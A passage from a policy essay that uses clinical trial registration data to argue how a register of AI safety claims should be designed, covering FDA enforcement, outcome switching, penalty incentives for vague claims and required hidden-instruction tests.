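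Profit doesn't explain all of the late reporting. After adjustment for other differences, companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time compared with universities and other non-industry sponsors. US government sponsors had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%. The largest sponsors had nearly 12 times the odds of the smallest, which suggests that many late reports came from organisations without the staff or routines to file them. Small AI vendors could have the same trouble. But once a trial was overdue, a company's results were more likely to stay unreported than a university's, and some of those companies may have been withholding bad news.

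Enforcement has been rare. According to slides by the FDA, which regulates medicines as well as medical devices, a sponsor can face a penalty of up to $10,000 a day, but only if it doesn't fix the violation within 30 days of a formal notice. A sponsor can therefore ignore its deadline, wait for a notice and then post the results without paying anything. By July 2026, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed eight recipients of notices and no penalties. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent two more notices in October.

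In March 2026 the FDA also sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results. A sponsor could owe $3.65 million for ignoring a notice for a year, but with ten notices for 3,000 trials, or one in 300, its expected penalty would be only about $12,000. The FDA (2026) estimates that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the reporting duty still have no results on the register. DeVito and colleagues found 36.2% in 2019, though they used a different method.

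Compliance was much better when sponsors needed something from the regulator. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials behind approved neuropsychiatric drugs. Before the law applied, 10 of 101 trials had results on the register, compared with all 41 afterwards. The sample is small and includes only approved drugs, but companies had an obvious reason to keep their records in order while the FDA decided whether they could sell a drug. An AI register could create the same incentive if developers needed a complete entry to sell to public bodies.

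Posting a result doesn't prevent a sponsor from changing what it promised to measure. Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (*Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, 2023) followed every version of the register entries for 1,746 randomised trials at German university hospitals, and compared a random sample of 292 with their published papers. In 55% of the sample, the primary outcome had changed at some point, and in 23% the change was major, such as dropping an outcome or adding a new one. Only two of the 161 papers on trials with a change mentioned the change.

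In 14% of the sample, the latest register entry matched the paper, so only someone who read the older versions would have noticed the change. A developer could do the same by declaring a failure threshold of 0.2%, finding a failure rate of 1% and quietly raising the threshold to 2%. If the register showed only the current text, the developer would appear to have kept its promise.

Not every change is dishonest. Some only add detail, and the German researchers often disagreed at first about how to classify differences between an entry and a paper. Other studies also find many mismatches. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found at least one discrepancy between the registered and published results of 74% of late-stage trials in leading journals. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary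 outcomes* reports major differences in the primary outcome for 26.7% of 285 trials in gastroenterology and liver disease. The most common difference was in when the researchers measured the outcome.

Vague entries make such changes harder to detect. An earlier analysis, *Trial Publication after Registration in ClinicalTrials.Gov*, found that only 66% of trials stated a primary outcome, and many of those outcomes were too imprecise for readers to tell whether the researchers had switched outcomes. For example, a sponsor that registers "improved health" can later report almost any outcome without contradicting its entry.

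### Which rules produce vague declarations

AI developers can also avoid penalties by making claims that nobody can disprove, such as "our model is designed to resist hidden instructions". The chance of detection is then close to zero, so the size of the penalty hardly matters. Larger penalties can even push honest developers towards such wording.

Suppose a precise claim earns a developer €100,000 and a vague one earns €60,000. Even after careful testing, there is a 5% chance that the precise figure is wrong and a 50% chance that someone would notice the error. With a €1 million penalty, the precise claim has an expected penalty of €25,000, so it still earns more than the vague one. With a €2 million penalty, the expected penalty is €50,000, and the developer earns more by being vague. A much lower penalty for developers that ran the required test and reported the result honestly would solve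 this without reducing the penalty for lying.

A developer that must keep its safety commitments can respond by committing to less. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments. The finding doesn't establish why the companies did so. California's law permits such changes if a developer publishes its reasons.

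| Rules | What pays best for the developer or vendor | What users are likely to do |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary filing, free wording, no retests | Publish good results and keep quiet about bad ones | Trust silence too much |
| Heavy penalties, free wording | Promise little, in general terms | Test for themselves or guess |
| Duty to publish tests, but no duty to run them | Test less | Learn only that there is little to read |
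| Full compensation for users who rely on an entry, few official retests | File false figures if nobody else checks | Stop testing |
| Required tests, fixed fields, visible old versions, random retests, and compensation for users who made basic checks | Test properly and declare a figure with a small margin | Check their own version, settings and results |

The last of the five combinations is the best for accuracy, but it depends on the registrar retesting entries and collecting penalties. If the registrar seldom enforced the legal duty, many entries would probably be late or missing, as has happened in the American trial register.

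Required tests also have a drawback, because companies have little reason to test beyond them. Polinsky and Shavell mention that US bicycle makers must test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. If the register required hidden-instruction tests only in English, a vendor might avoid testing Polish CVs because it would have to publish any bad result. The registrar could reduce this problem by changing part of the required test each year and announcing the new part only after vendors had filed the versions they wanted to sell.
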